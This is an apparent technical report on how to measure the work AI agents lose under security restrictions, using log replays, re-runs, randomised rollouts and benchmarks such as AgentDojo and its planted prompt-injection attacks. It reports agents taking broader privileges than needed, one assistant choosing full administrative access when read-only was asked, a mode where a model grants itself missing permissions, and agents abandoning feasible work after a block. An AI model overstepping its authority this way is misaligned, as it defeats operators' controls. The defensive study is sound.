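The upper bound isn't an estimate of the likely loss. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire when the numbers feed into later decisions. If the finance operator plans for three failed tasks a month, it may overestimate the loss from the ledger rule and reject a rule worth having.

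Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the data with a prior, the probabilities that somebody assigned to different rates before seeing the data. They caution that priors intended to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. If the operator's prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected loss after a month without flips is about one task a month. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about half a task. Winkler and colleagues therefore want the prior to include what people already know. The finance staff, for example, may know that they export the ledger at the end of every quarter.

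### What can a zero hide?

Suppose that 40 tasks in the last week of each quarter need the ledger, and no other tasks do. A trial in May would show no flips, but the rule would block 40 of the quarter's 3,000 tasks, or 1.3%. That is more than four times the 0.3% bound, which assumed that every task had the same probability of a flip. Instead of waiting for the next quarter-end, the operator could replay records from an earlier one. Emergencies are harder to cover because they aren't scheduled. The operator would have to think in advance of cases such as the bank needing the ledger within an hour to trace a fraudulent payment.

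The agent itself may change after the trial. AWS notes that agents on AgentCore's default settings use the model Amazon currently recommends, and that these defaults can change. A new model might export the whole ledger where the old one looked up individual payments.

A zero can also mean that the rule doesn't work where the operator installed it. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested this on Oathpost, a system that can check an agent's calls in four places: in the agent's own code, at a gateway in front of a tool server, at a proxy on the network, and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. All four consult the same policy engine but pass it different information. If a call arrived without a destination, the engine treated any rule about destinations as not applicable and allowed the call, even if the rule was a list of approved destinations. Such a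 rule would never show a flip in log-only mode or block anything once active.

Shaw sent 1,540 test cases through each of the four places. The gateway could not carry 1,195 of them to the engine without changing their meaning, the hook 1,188, and the proxy 367. These numbers don't show how often real rules fail this way, because the cases were synthetic, Shaw built both the system and the tests, and most of the gaps at the gateway and the hook came from how the tests were set up. When the engine received the same case from two places, it made the same decision.

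The finance operator can check for this problem by having the agent export a dummy ledger during the trial. If the flip count stays at zero, the rule isn't working. The test should use the same route as real work, because a rule at the gateway can't count requests that bypass the gateway. AWS notes that callers can directly reach an agent hosted on AgentCore unless the operator configures it to accept requests only from the gateway.

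Other calls never reach the engine. In Oathpost, the hook couldn't process whole numbers of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more, so it didn't send the engine any calls that contained them. Depending on the settings, it either refused the call or left the decision to the coding agent's own permission system, and in both cases the engine recorded no decision. A 17-digit account number would cause this if the agent sent it as a number. The agent could then lose a legitimate action, and no flip count would include the loss.

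AgentCore sometimes evaluates log-only policies only partially, and AWS counts these incomplete evaluations separately. If they affect 20 of the finance agent's 1,000 tasks, a count of zero would-be blocks covers only the other 980. This barely changes the 3/*n* bound if the 20 tasks are a random selection. But if they are all unusually long or complicated, they may be the ones the rule would block, and enforcing it could block up to 2% of the month's tasks.

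A log-only trial can also miss how new policies interact, because AgentCore evaluates each log-only policy with the active ones but not with the other log-only ones. For example, if the finance agent can't yet issue credit notes, an operator might test two policies in log-only mode, one permitting credit notes and the other forbidding any above $1,000. The ban shows no flips, because the engine already refuses every credit note for lack of a permission. Once both policies are active, the ban will block every credit note above $1,000.

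Rules that depend on earlier events can interact similarly. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine records an action as a "response" if a policy permitted it and it was completed, and as an "error" if a policy denied it. Suppose one log-only rule forbids opening attachments from unlisted suppliers, and another forbids sending a payment notice unless the agent has opened the invoice within the past hour. During the trial the agent opens every invoice, so the payment-notice rule shows no flips. If both rules were enforced, the engine would stop the agent from opening invoices from unlisted suppliers, and would then block the payment notices for those invoices too.

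The same mechanism can make a trial overstate the loss. For example, an agent might try to send an email every ten minutes under a limit of three sent emails an hour. In log-only mode every email goes out, so the agent stays over the limit and the engine flags every email after the third. Under enforcement, refused emails wouldn't count towards the limit, and about half would get through.

As with log replay, even an accurate flip count doesn't show how many tasks would fail, because every flagged call goes ahead during the trial. To find out, the operator has to enforce the rule on at least part of the agent's work.

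## How many tasks fail once actions are blocked?

An agent can still complete a task after one of its calls is blocked. When the operator enforces the email rule, the finance agent receives an error message instead of confirmation that its email was sent. It may then retry the call, find another way to do the task, ask a person, give up, or deliver a poorer result.

### What agents do after a refusal

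A guardrail can block many actions while causing few additional tasks to fail, as the *LEANGUARD* tests show. Five models each attempted 278 simulated customer-service tasks with and without the guardrail. When refusals came without an explanation, the guardrail stopped 620 distinct actions. The agents later met the missing requirement, for example by asking the customer to confirm, and completed only 34 of those actions (5.5%). Yet the success rate fell only from 72.7% to 68.9%, a net loss of about 53 runs out of 1,390. The 586 actions that were never completed can lead to so few extra failures because one run may contain several refused actions, some runs would have failed anyway, and some of the actions were mistakes.

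The wording of a refusal may also matter. When the guardrail named the violated rule and gave a hint, agents recovered 9.1% of the denied actions, and their success rate was 70.9%. The remaining 1.8-point gap with the unrestricted agents is small enough to be due to chance.

Operators can also tell an agent how to respond when an action is blocked. In one mode of *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In another, it suggests a way to do the task without the resource or asks how to proceed. In the most permissive mode, a model identifies the missing permission and grants it without asking anyone, which largely defeats the purpose of the restriction.

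*AgentGuard* (2026), which adds learned guardrails to a coding agent, reports a loss of useful work in 55 of 300 runs. The main remaining problem it identifies is that agents abandon feasible work after a guardrail intervenes. Some of the work lost to a restriction therefore depends on how the agent reacts, and a more resourceful agent could lose less under the same policy.

Enforcing restrictions can even raise an agent's success rate. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turned an airline's written policy into rules that check an agent's tool calls. With the rules enforced, the success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That increase could be chance, but the share of tasks the agent completed in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, a change that is unlikely to be chance. Yu and colleagues had first replayed the rules over recorded runs of an unrestricted agent. In runs where that agent had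 passed its task, the rules would have refused 5 of its 6 booking calls and 31 of its 43 flight changes. Counting those refusals as failures would have wrongly predicted a large drop in the success rate.

Most refusals in the replay occurred because the agent had made a second change relying on a single confirmation from the customer. In a live run, the agent could ask again and continue. Other blocked calls would have broken the airline's policy and left the booking records in the wrong state, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Blocking them gave the agent a chance to correct its plan.

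The size of the loss also depends on what counts as success. Yu and colleagues found that the success rate in the retail tasks fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be due to chance. But 52 of the unrestricted agent's 239 successes included an action that broke the shop's policy. If we count only successes without a violation, the rate rises from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of that gain disappears if one confirmation may cover several changes that the agent has announced together. An operator should therefore decide which results it would accept as useful work before comparing the two rates.

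### Why the log stops being a guide

After the first block, the agent's recorded actions soon stop being a good predictor of what it will do. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time. By then, the two runs were on different parts of the website.

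Some of this divergence would have happened anyway, because agents vary from run to run. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) separated this variation from the effect of switching models by restarting recorded coding tasks partway through, once with a different model and once with the original model as a control. When the restart came early, 74 to 77% of the runs with a new model departed from the record at the first action after the restart, compared with 6 to 35% of the controls. Only 3 to 8% of the recorded steps after the switch matched what the agent did.

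Switching models is a bigger change than refusing one email, so these figures don't predict how much a restriction would change an agent's actions. But in more than 90% of the control runs, one of the two models departed from its own record, even on the setting that is supposed to make output repeatable. So if the finance agent takes a new path after the operator adds a rule, the rule may not be the cause.

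Statisticians can sometimes correct old data for a new policy through importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded runs that would be likelier under the new conditions. The weight of a run is a product over its steps:

*w* = product over all steps *t* of *P*new(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / *P*old(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's action at step *t*, *h*ₜ is everything that happened before it, and *P*old and *P*new are the probabilities of that action under the old and new conditions. Gonuguntla points out that over 50 steps the product varies so much between runs that a few runs get almost all the weight. The correction also needs recorded examples of what the agent would do under the new conditions, and an agent that can write any text has too many possible actions for a log to cover.

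This problem is worse for a new restriction. The finance agent's log contains no runs in which the email rule blocked a message, so there are none to weight more heavily.

### Agents use more powerful tools than they need

Logs can also lead readers to overestimate how much an agent needs a permission, because agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task requires. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), using 544 simulated scenarios from eight fields, including databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario offered six tools, three with narrow powers and three with broad ones. For instance, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent might read only the calendar or open a whole workspace that also contains email and files. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could do the job alone.

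The narrow tools returned temporary faults, such as connection errors, and the agent had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which the agent used a broad tool when it had not yet tried a narrow one that was sufficient. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%.

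Faults made the use of broad tools much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. An operator who sees heavy use of broad tools in logs from a week with an unreliable network might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent can't work without them.

These rates don't show how often real tasks could be done with narrower tools, because Yang and colleagues deliberately made every narrow tool sufficient. But in practice, agents do sometimes choose broader access than a task needs. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

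Further training can reduce the habit. It cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little effect on its scores on general tests. Instructions to prefer narrow tools also helped, but they helped less once the tools began to fail.

### Four designs and what each estimates

An operator can study the effect of a block in four main ways, which estimate different things because they differ in how much they hold fixed.

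| Design | What stays the same | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of one fixed request | The request and the state of the system | Whether each policy lets the request through | What the agent does next |
| Re-run on recorded tool outputs | Everything the agent has seen so far | The agent's next decision | Results of any new action |
| Full re-run in a copy | The task and its starting state | Whether the task succeeds in the copy | Whatever the copy doesn't reproduce |
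| Randomised rollout | The mix of live work, on average | The loss in real work | Which individual tasks the rule broke |

Hagverdiyev's *Compromise Is Not Consequence* uses the first design. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to read a file and report its contents, but the file contains an instruction to delete it. If the agent requests the deletion, the test saves that request and sends it unchanged to four versions of the service. One has broad permissions, and the other three allow only what the task needs. The test resets the service each time, so any difference in the result must come from the permissions.

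The experiment tested five small models, run on a local computer, in 128 hand-written scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Under the broad policy, 1,649 harmful requests were carried out, compared with none under the three narrow policies. The narrow policies also blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests that the agents made. A general rule is unlikely to work as well, because Hagverdiyev specified the correct permissions for each task in advance.

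After each refusal, the agent could make one more decision. Hagverdiyev counted that decision as a safe continuation if the agent took a permitted action that succeeded, or called no tool. Under the simplest of the narrow policies, the rate of safe continuation ranged from 54% for Mistral 7B to 100% for Qwen3 4B, so the same policy can disrupt one model far more than another.

Continuing safely after a refusal doesn't mean that the agent finished the task. An agent that simply stopped after the refusal counted as a success, and the main experiment didn't check whether final answers were correct. The blocked requests also fell outside the user's task, so the agent only had to return to its original work. Recovery is harder when the policy blocks a step that the task needs, as the email rule does. A small extension with six AgentDojo tasks did score the results, and one model completed 9 of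 24 harmless runs under both the broad and the narrow policy. With so few runs and such a low success rate, the extension could have missed even a substantial loss.

The second design shows the agent's reaction more directly. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose a "mock replay", in which an agent reworks an old case using the recorded tool outputs instead of contacting live systems. They intend it for comparing models or prompts and have not yet published full results. To test a restriction, the finance operator could replay a case up to the blocked email, replace the recorded confirmation with a refusal, and see what the agent does next. It could repeat this a hundred times at little expense and count how often the agent retries, asks for help or gives up.

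The replay fails as soon as the agent takes an action that isn't in the record. If the agent looks for the supplier's online portal, for example, there may be no recorded output to return. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system that returns recorded results only while the agent's calls match the record, and runs everything from the changed step onwards live. The live part requires a working environment, which leads to the third design.

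### Re-running whole tasks

In a full re-run, the agent attempts the task from the beginning in a copy of its environment, once with the restriction and once without. The *LEANGUARD* and *NOMOS* success rates come from such re-runs. Programming environments are the easiest to copy because everything fits in a container that software can rebuild. Gonuguntla reconstructed 707 of 708 restarted tasks exactly. A finance department would need a test mail server, a copy of its payment system and simulated replies from suppliers, and its estimate would be only as accurate as those simulations.

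Leaving the new rules in log-only mode during the unrestricted runs lets the operator see which of those runs the rules would have affected, and compare them with the restricted runs the rules did affect. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) uses log-only mode this way in its benchmark tests.

A single run of each task is rarely enough to measure a restriction's effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a study of 60,000 coding runs in which the success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repeats of the same test. That variation could easily hide a 3-point drop caused by a restriction. In one of Jarmak's own tests, one set-up initially scored 0.054 higher than another on a scale from 0 to 1. After three runs of each, the gap shrank to 0.0035, and a task that had seemed to improve by 0.3 showed no difference.

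Suppose the finance operator builds a test copy and re-runs the 150 tasks that the email rule affects. All 150 had succeeded in the original month. With the rule in force, they turn out as follows:

- 90 finish by another route, for example when the agent posts a payment notice on the supplier's portal.
- 30 finish after a person approves one email.
- 30 fail.

The agent would therefore complete 870 of the month's 1,000 tasks, or 87%. The loss is 3 percentage points, much less than the 15-point upper limit from replay. The rule also blocks 3% of calls, but the two figures need not match. If the agent had found no other routes, the same 600 blocked calls could have made 120 otherwise successful tasks fail, even with the 30 approvals.

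Besides the 30 failures, the capability cost includes the 30 approvals and any slower or poorer results among the other 90 tasks, such as a payment notice posted on a portal that the supplier rarely checks.

The operator should also re-run the 150 tasks without the rule, because a few might fail by chance. If 5 fail in these re-runs, the operator should attribute about 25 of the 30 failures to the rule. For simplicity, suppose that all 150 succeed again, so the loss is 30 tasks.

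### How large must a randomised rollout be?

The operator can check whether the test copy was realistic only by trying the rule on live work. In a randomised rollout, the operator randomly assigns each new task to one of two groups and enforces the rule in only one. Months with easier tasks and more skilful users should then affect both groups equally.

Suppose the operator wants to detect a fall in the completion rate from *p*₁ = 90% to *p*₂ = 87%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the rule costs nothing (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). The standard formula for the number of tasks in each group is:

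*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. The term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1131 = 0.2031, and the squared difference is 0.0009, so *n* is about 1,770 tasks per group, or about 3,540 in total. That is three and a half months of the agent's work, during which half of the tasks would run without the protection the rule is meant to provide.

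The trial could take even longer if suppliers have more than one task each. When a supplier has tasks in both groups, what happens in one group may affect results in the other, for instance when a late payment notice leads to a complaint. The operator can avoid this by assigning all of a supplier's tasks to the same group, but tasks for the same supplier tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. With *m* tasks per supplier and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the required number of tasks is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For four tasks per supplier and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, and each group needs about 2,830 tasks.

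The trial is so large because the rule does not affect 85% of the tasks, which add random variation but no information about the rule's effect. Among the affected tasks, the rule causes 30 failures in 150, lowering the success rate by 20 points. If such tasks succeed 95% of the time without the rule and 75% with it, the same formula requires only about 46 tasks per group. The operator then multiplies the 20 points by the 15% of tasks affected to get the overall loss, which is again 3 points.

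Re-running only the affected tasks therefore takes far fewer runs. Even if the operator runs all 150 both with and without the rule, it needs 300 runs in the copy, compared with 3,540 live tasks. Using the same tasks in both groups also helps because, as Jarmak explains, subtracting the two results task by task removes much of the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. This comparison works only if both runs start from the same state. Jarmak had to reject one planned comparison because one version altered the code before the agent saw it and the other didn't.

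The operator can apply the same idea to live work by enforcing the rule in one group, running it in log-only mode in the other, and comparing only the tasks in which the rule fires at least once. If the rule fires in 15% of tasks, the operator would collect the 92 it needs from about 610 tasks, in less than three weeks. The comparison is fair only if the rule changes nothing before it first fires. If the agent's instructions mention the rule, the agent may avoid some emails from the start, and the flagged tasks in the two groups will no longer be comparable.

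Many companies prefer a staged rollout, in which a change first applies to a small share of the work and then to more. This limits the damage from a badly written rule but is a weak test for small losses. If the finance operator applies the email rule to a random 5% of tasks for a month, the rule will cover only 50 tasks. The completion rate on those tasks would have to fall from 90% to about 72% for the operator to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If the first stage shows no drop, a very large loss is unlikely, but a loss of 3 points is still possible.

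### When two restrictions break a task together

A test of one rule at a time can miss losses that appear only when several are in force. Suppose that 60 of the 90 rerouted tasks succeed because the agent uses a supplier's portal. The operator is also considering a rule that would bar the agent from these portals. For these 60 tasks, the results would be:

| | Portals allowed | Portals blocked |
|---|---|---|
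| Email to anyone | 60 succeed | 60 succeed |
| Email to approved recipients only | 60 succeed | 0 succeed |

Neither rule alone lowers the completion rate here, because each leaves one route open. Together they block both routes, and the rate falls from 87% to 81%. An operator who tested each rule separately and added up the losses would miss all 60 failures that the combination causes.

The number of tasks each rule appears to break also depends on whether the other rule is already in force. Adding either rule alone breaks none of the 60 tasks, but lifting either one when both are in force restores all 60. An operator could therefore correctly report that the portal rule breaks no tasks or that it breaks 60. Because the tasks fail only when both rules are in force, it makes little sense to divide the loss between them.

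Two rules can block the same way of completing a task. The rule added first then causes all the resulting failures, and the second appears to cause none. Removing only one of them later restores nothing, because the other still blocks that route, so the operator may conclude that neither rule causes failures.

Agents fail more tasks in tests of combined defences, though not always because the defences interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (2026) compared 26 pairs of prompt injection defences with each defence used alone. On average, agents completed fewer harmless tasks with a pair than with the better of its two defences. This doesn't prove interference, because the second defence might cause separate failures of its own.

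*The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which four defences around an agent's memory together prevented one component from reaching the stored data. That component then failed on every question. The experimenters noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the reported runs. They warn that if the failure had been silent, they might have mistaken a wiring error for a real loss of capability caused by the defences.

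Even a single rule can block the only actions that could satisfy it. Yu and colleagues had a model translate a shop's policy into rules. The policy said to authenticate customers before doing anything else, and the model turned this into a ban on every tool until the customer was authenticated. The ban included the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have started work. A simple check of each rule against the list of tools found the problem before anyone enforced the rule.

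Combinations of rules are harder to check, since ten rules that can each be on or off produce 1,024 combinations, too many to re-run. But the operator can see from the successful re-runs which routes the agent now depends on. Since 60 of the finance agent's tasks rely on supplier portals, the operator should re-run those 60 with the email rule in force before restricting the portals.

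## How much capability do restricted agents lose in benchmark tests?

In published tests, restricted agents' task completion rates are between 0 and about 30 percentage points lower than those of unrestricted agents. The loss depends on the kind of restriction, the model, and whether a person can approve blocked actions. Most of these tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of simulated tasks with automatic scoring, which researchers run with and without the restriction.

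### How AgentDojo scores useful work

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark that many designers of restrictions use. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office with email, a calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; travel booking; and a bank account. A user might ask the agent to find a password-reset link in an email or carry out the items on a to-do list. The benchmark also has 629 security tests, which plant hostile instructions in the data the agent reads.

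A program scores each task as a success or a failure. According to *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the program compares either the final state of the simulated environment or the agent's sequence of tool calls with the task's specification. Researchers measure capability by the task completion rate when there are no attacks, and protection by the share of attacks that fail.

Benchmark scores can understate how much capability restricted agents lose, because the agents sometimes pass tasks they shouldn't be able to do. Costa and colleagues tested an agent that could never read untrusted text, and it still passed some tasks that required reading it. Sometimes the agent guessed correctly, and in other cases the check was incomplete or doing nothing was the right result.

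### Losses with FIDES and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, keeps untrusted text in variables. A second model, which has no tools, can summarise a variable or extract a detail from it for the agent to pass on.

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo five times with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last row of this table weights each setting by its number of tasks.

| Setting | Tasks | Unrestricted agent | FIDES, policy off | FIDES, policy on |
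|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 75.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 16 | 98.8% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| All | 97 | 81.9% | 61.0% | 51.7% |

The overall loss was 30 points. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) similarly puts the loss from systems such as FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30%. The policy stopped every attack in the benchmark, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the unrestricted agent.

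Only about 9 of the 30 points are lost by switching the policy on. The other 21 are lost even with the policy off, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the second model when it should have. A better model reduces this part of the loss. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before acting, the task completion rate of FIDES with the policy off was only 6.3 points lower than that of the unrestricted agent.

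GPT-4o still benefits from the variables. When Costa and colleagues applied the same policy to an ordinary agent that reads everything directly, it completed only 41% of the tasks. Once that agent opened an untrusted email, the policy could block consequential actions for the rest of the task.

Some tasks conflict with the policy no matter how capable the model is. In 20 of the 97 tasks, the agent has to read untrusted data to decide what to do next, and 16 of these are in the bank and Slack settings. For example, a user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which include scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. The policy is working as designed, but this is a false block because the file is harmless and the user wanted the payment.

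Other blocks happen because the agent takes an unnecessary step. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the agent listed all the channels. The list contained untrusted text, so the agent could no longer do what the user had asked.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) constrains the agent's plan more tightly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete program for the task. A second model handles untrusted data but can't call tools. The data can determine which branch of the program runs, but can't add steps to it. If the finance agent worked this way, its program could pay an invoice that matches an order and hold one that doesn't. But if a supplier wrote back with a question the program didn't cover, the agent couldn't look up the answer.

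Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The researchers set no rules about which data could go where, so these losses come from CaMeL's planning method alone. An operator's own rules could add to them.

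Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Some were hard to notice. When a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the main agent's program continued as normal. The experimenters also had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the program has to process results that the planning model hasn't seen. An operator adopting CaMeL would have to do this once for each set of tools.

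### How many approvals does each agent get?

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, object that the usual comparison is unfair. The unrestricted agent may do anything, as if a person were there to approve every action, while the restricted agent must finish without help and can fail a task when an action is blocked. But many commercial agents stop to ask for approval. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, can read files on its own in a popular code editor but asks the user before other kinds of tool call.

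They propose two measures that take human help into account. TCR@*k* is the task completion rate when each task may use at most *k* human interventions, and the human approval load is the total number of interventions in completed tasks. If *v*(*i*) is the number of interventions in task *i*, and there are *n* tasks, then:

TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*(*i*) ≤ *k*) / *n*

human approval load = sum of *v*(*i*) over all completed tasks

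TCR@0 therefore measures what the agent can do alone, and TCR@∞ what it can do with unlimited approvals.

Before the email rule, the finance agent completed 90% of its tasks without approvals. With the rule, it completes 840 of 1,000 alone and another 30 after a person approves one email, so TCR@0 is 84% and TCR@1 is 87%. Suppose the agent gives up without asking in the 30 tasks it now fails because of the rule, so allowing more approvals per task makes no difference. The rule then lowers the completion rate by 6 points if nobody is available to approve emails. If somebody is, the rate falls by 3 points and that person has to approve 30 emails a month.

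The approval load leaves out failed tasks because Kolluri and colleagues expect a person would soon stop an agent that kept requesting blocked actions without making progress. But refusing those requests takes time too, so an operator should count them. Both measures also assume that people approve every legitimate request, but real reviewers make mistakes.

Whether a restricted agent appears to lose or gain capability can depend on the baseline. Kolluri and colleagues tested an ordinary GPT-4o agent that needed approval for every consequential action. The agent completed 72.2% of AgentDojo tasks with unlimited approvals and 28.0% with none. FIDES completed 50.3% with no approvals, which is about 22 points below the first baseline and 22 points above the second.

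The right comparison depends on what the operator would otherwise do. If staff now approve every payment and email, FIDES would let the agent do more on its own. But the finance operator currently lets its agent email anyone without asking, so the unrestricted agent's 90% is the correct baseline and the 6-point loss is real. The objection is still a good reason to report approvals alongside completion rates.

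### An agent that knows the rules

FIDES enforces rules that its agent isn't shown, so the agent can make a plan that the policy will block. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to avoid this. In PRUDENTIA, each tool's description includes the rule that applies to it, and the agent tracks whether its conversation is still trusted. Before opening a variable, the agent has to give its reason for needing the contents and list the tools it will call afterwards.

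PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving actions one at a time. For example, if an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve all ten actions.

With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | Human approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
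| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks without any approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. In this test, a capable model that knew the rules could avoid nearly all of the loss in completed tasks.

The same design made GPT-4o worse. Its TCR@0 fell from 50.3% with FIDES to 42.5% with PRUDENTIA, and its approval load rose from about 8 to 24. Telling an agent the rules seems to help only if its model is good enough to plan within them.

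PRUDENTIA also uses much more computing. With GPT-4o, a bank task cost 3.9 cents on average, compared with 0.4 cents for an ordinary agent under the same policy. With o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the average number of turns in a bank task rose from 2.6 to 7.9. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost or the number of turns. A few cents matter little if the agent saves someone from having to approve an action, but the extra turns could annoy a user who is waiting.

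### Writing a policy for each task

Tiffany and colleagues' system, Sapien, uses a model to write a new policy for every task. The policy-writing model receives the user's request and the tool documentation, but no emails or web pages that might contain an attack. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to list the transactions and then pay only a sender and an amount on that list.

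On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.8 Flash). Agents with a simpler policy, which only listed the tools allowed for each task, completed 0 to 2 fewer than agents with no policy.

Agents lose much less capability with Sapien than with FIDES, partly because Sapien permits more. If the user asks the agent to follow a to-do list on a web page, Sapien reads the page and writes further rules to fit it. FIDES would treat the page as untrusted and block the consequential actions. Sapien was also tested with newer models, so comparing the two losses doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from policy design. Even if an attacker had full control of the agent, Sapien's policies would have blocked 93 to 95% of the AgentDojo attacks.

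When Sapien made a task fail, the policy-writing model had often guessed wrongly about data it couldn't see. One policy specified the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". Another blocked a change to a rent "standing order" because the simulated bank had stored it as a single payment. Other policies left out a tool that the agent needed to look up information.

Agents often failed to recover from these mistakes. Across the four models, Sapien blocked 54 calls in 388 AgentDojo runs, and only 17 of the blocks (31%) were followed by an allowed call. Of the 20 runs with a block, 11 failed. The blocked call was usually the task's main action, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to perform it.

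Recovery was easier on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks that can take dozens of turns and involve more than 600 tools. The agent, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, recovered from 84% of blocked actions within one retry, and its completion rate was within 4% of that of an agent with no policy. In a 20-task sample with all four models, Sapien completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

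The Toolathlon comparison may understate how much capability restricted agents lose, because even the agent with "no policy" was partly restricted. Tiffany and colleagues had removed a tool that could run any Python program, since no policy could constrain it well. A handful of tasks would otherwise have used the tool, and the comparison leaves out any loss its removal caused.

Sapien slows agents down more than it lowers their task completion rate. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo, where tasks are short, writing the policy alone took 43 to 100 seconds, often longer than the whole task took without one. This delay would hardly be noticeable in overnight work, but it could make the agent too slow for someone who wants a quick answer.

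### Deleting a function or limiting when it runs

The simplest way to remove an excessive permission is to delete the function that uses it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with allowing the function only when a task calls for it. The paper studies agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. One example skill analyses a software project and sends the report to an outside address. Sending it is appropriate if the user asks for that, but excessive if the user only wants a local summary.

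Wu and colleagues identified excessive actions in 95 skills and tested two ways of restricting them on 249 legitimate tasks. The agent completed 144 tasks (58%) when they deleted the actions and all 249 when they added conditions instead. Evidently, many tasks needed actions that were excessive in others.

Wu and colleagues counted 472 cases in which a skill took an excessive action during a particular task, and 54 remained after the conditions were added. The conditions are instructions within the skill, and the agent sometimes overlooked them when the surrounding text was complicated. A rule enforced outside the model would be harder to overlook, but might also block more legitimate work. The perfect completion rate may overstate performance on new tasks, because the 249 test tasks appear to be the same generated tasks from which the system derived its conditions.

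Another compromise is to hide a risky tool until the agent has permission to use it. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) tested this on their own benchmark in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. For instance, the agent sees the tool for sending email only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. They report that agents still completed the tasks that needed such tools.

The paper also defines an over-block rate, the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the agent never saw a tool it needed and could have been authorised to use. The rate is useful to any operator that hides tools, because the logs don't show such losses.

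### Training an agent to use less authority

An agent that rarely tries to exceed its authority should trigger fewer blocks. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to behave this way. They gave each task a limit on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and making changes that persist. For each kind, the excess is:

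excess = max(0, highest authority used − authority the task needs)

Training rewarded the model for completing tasks and penalised it for excess authority. It also penalised attempts that the environment blocked, so the model couldn't rely on the safeguards to catch its mistakes.

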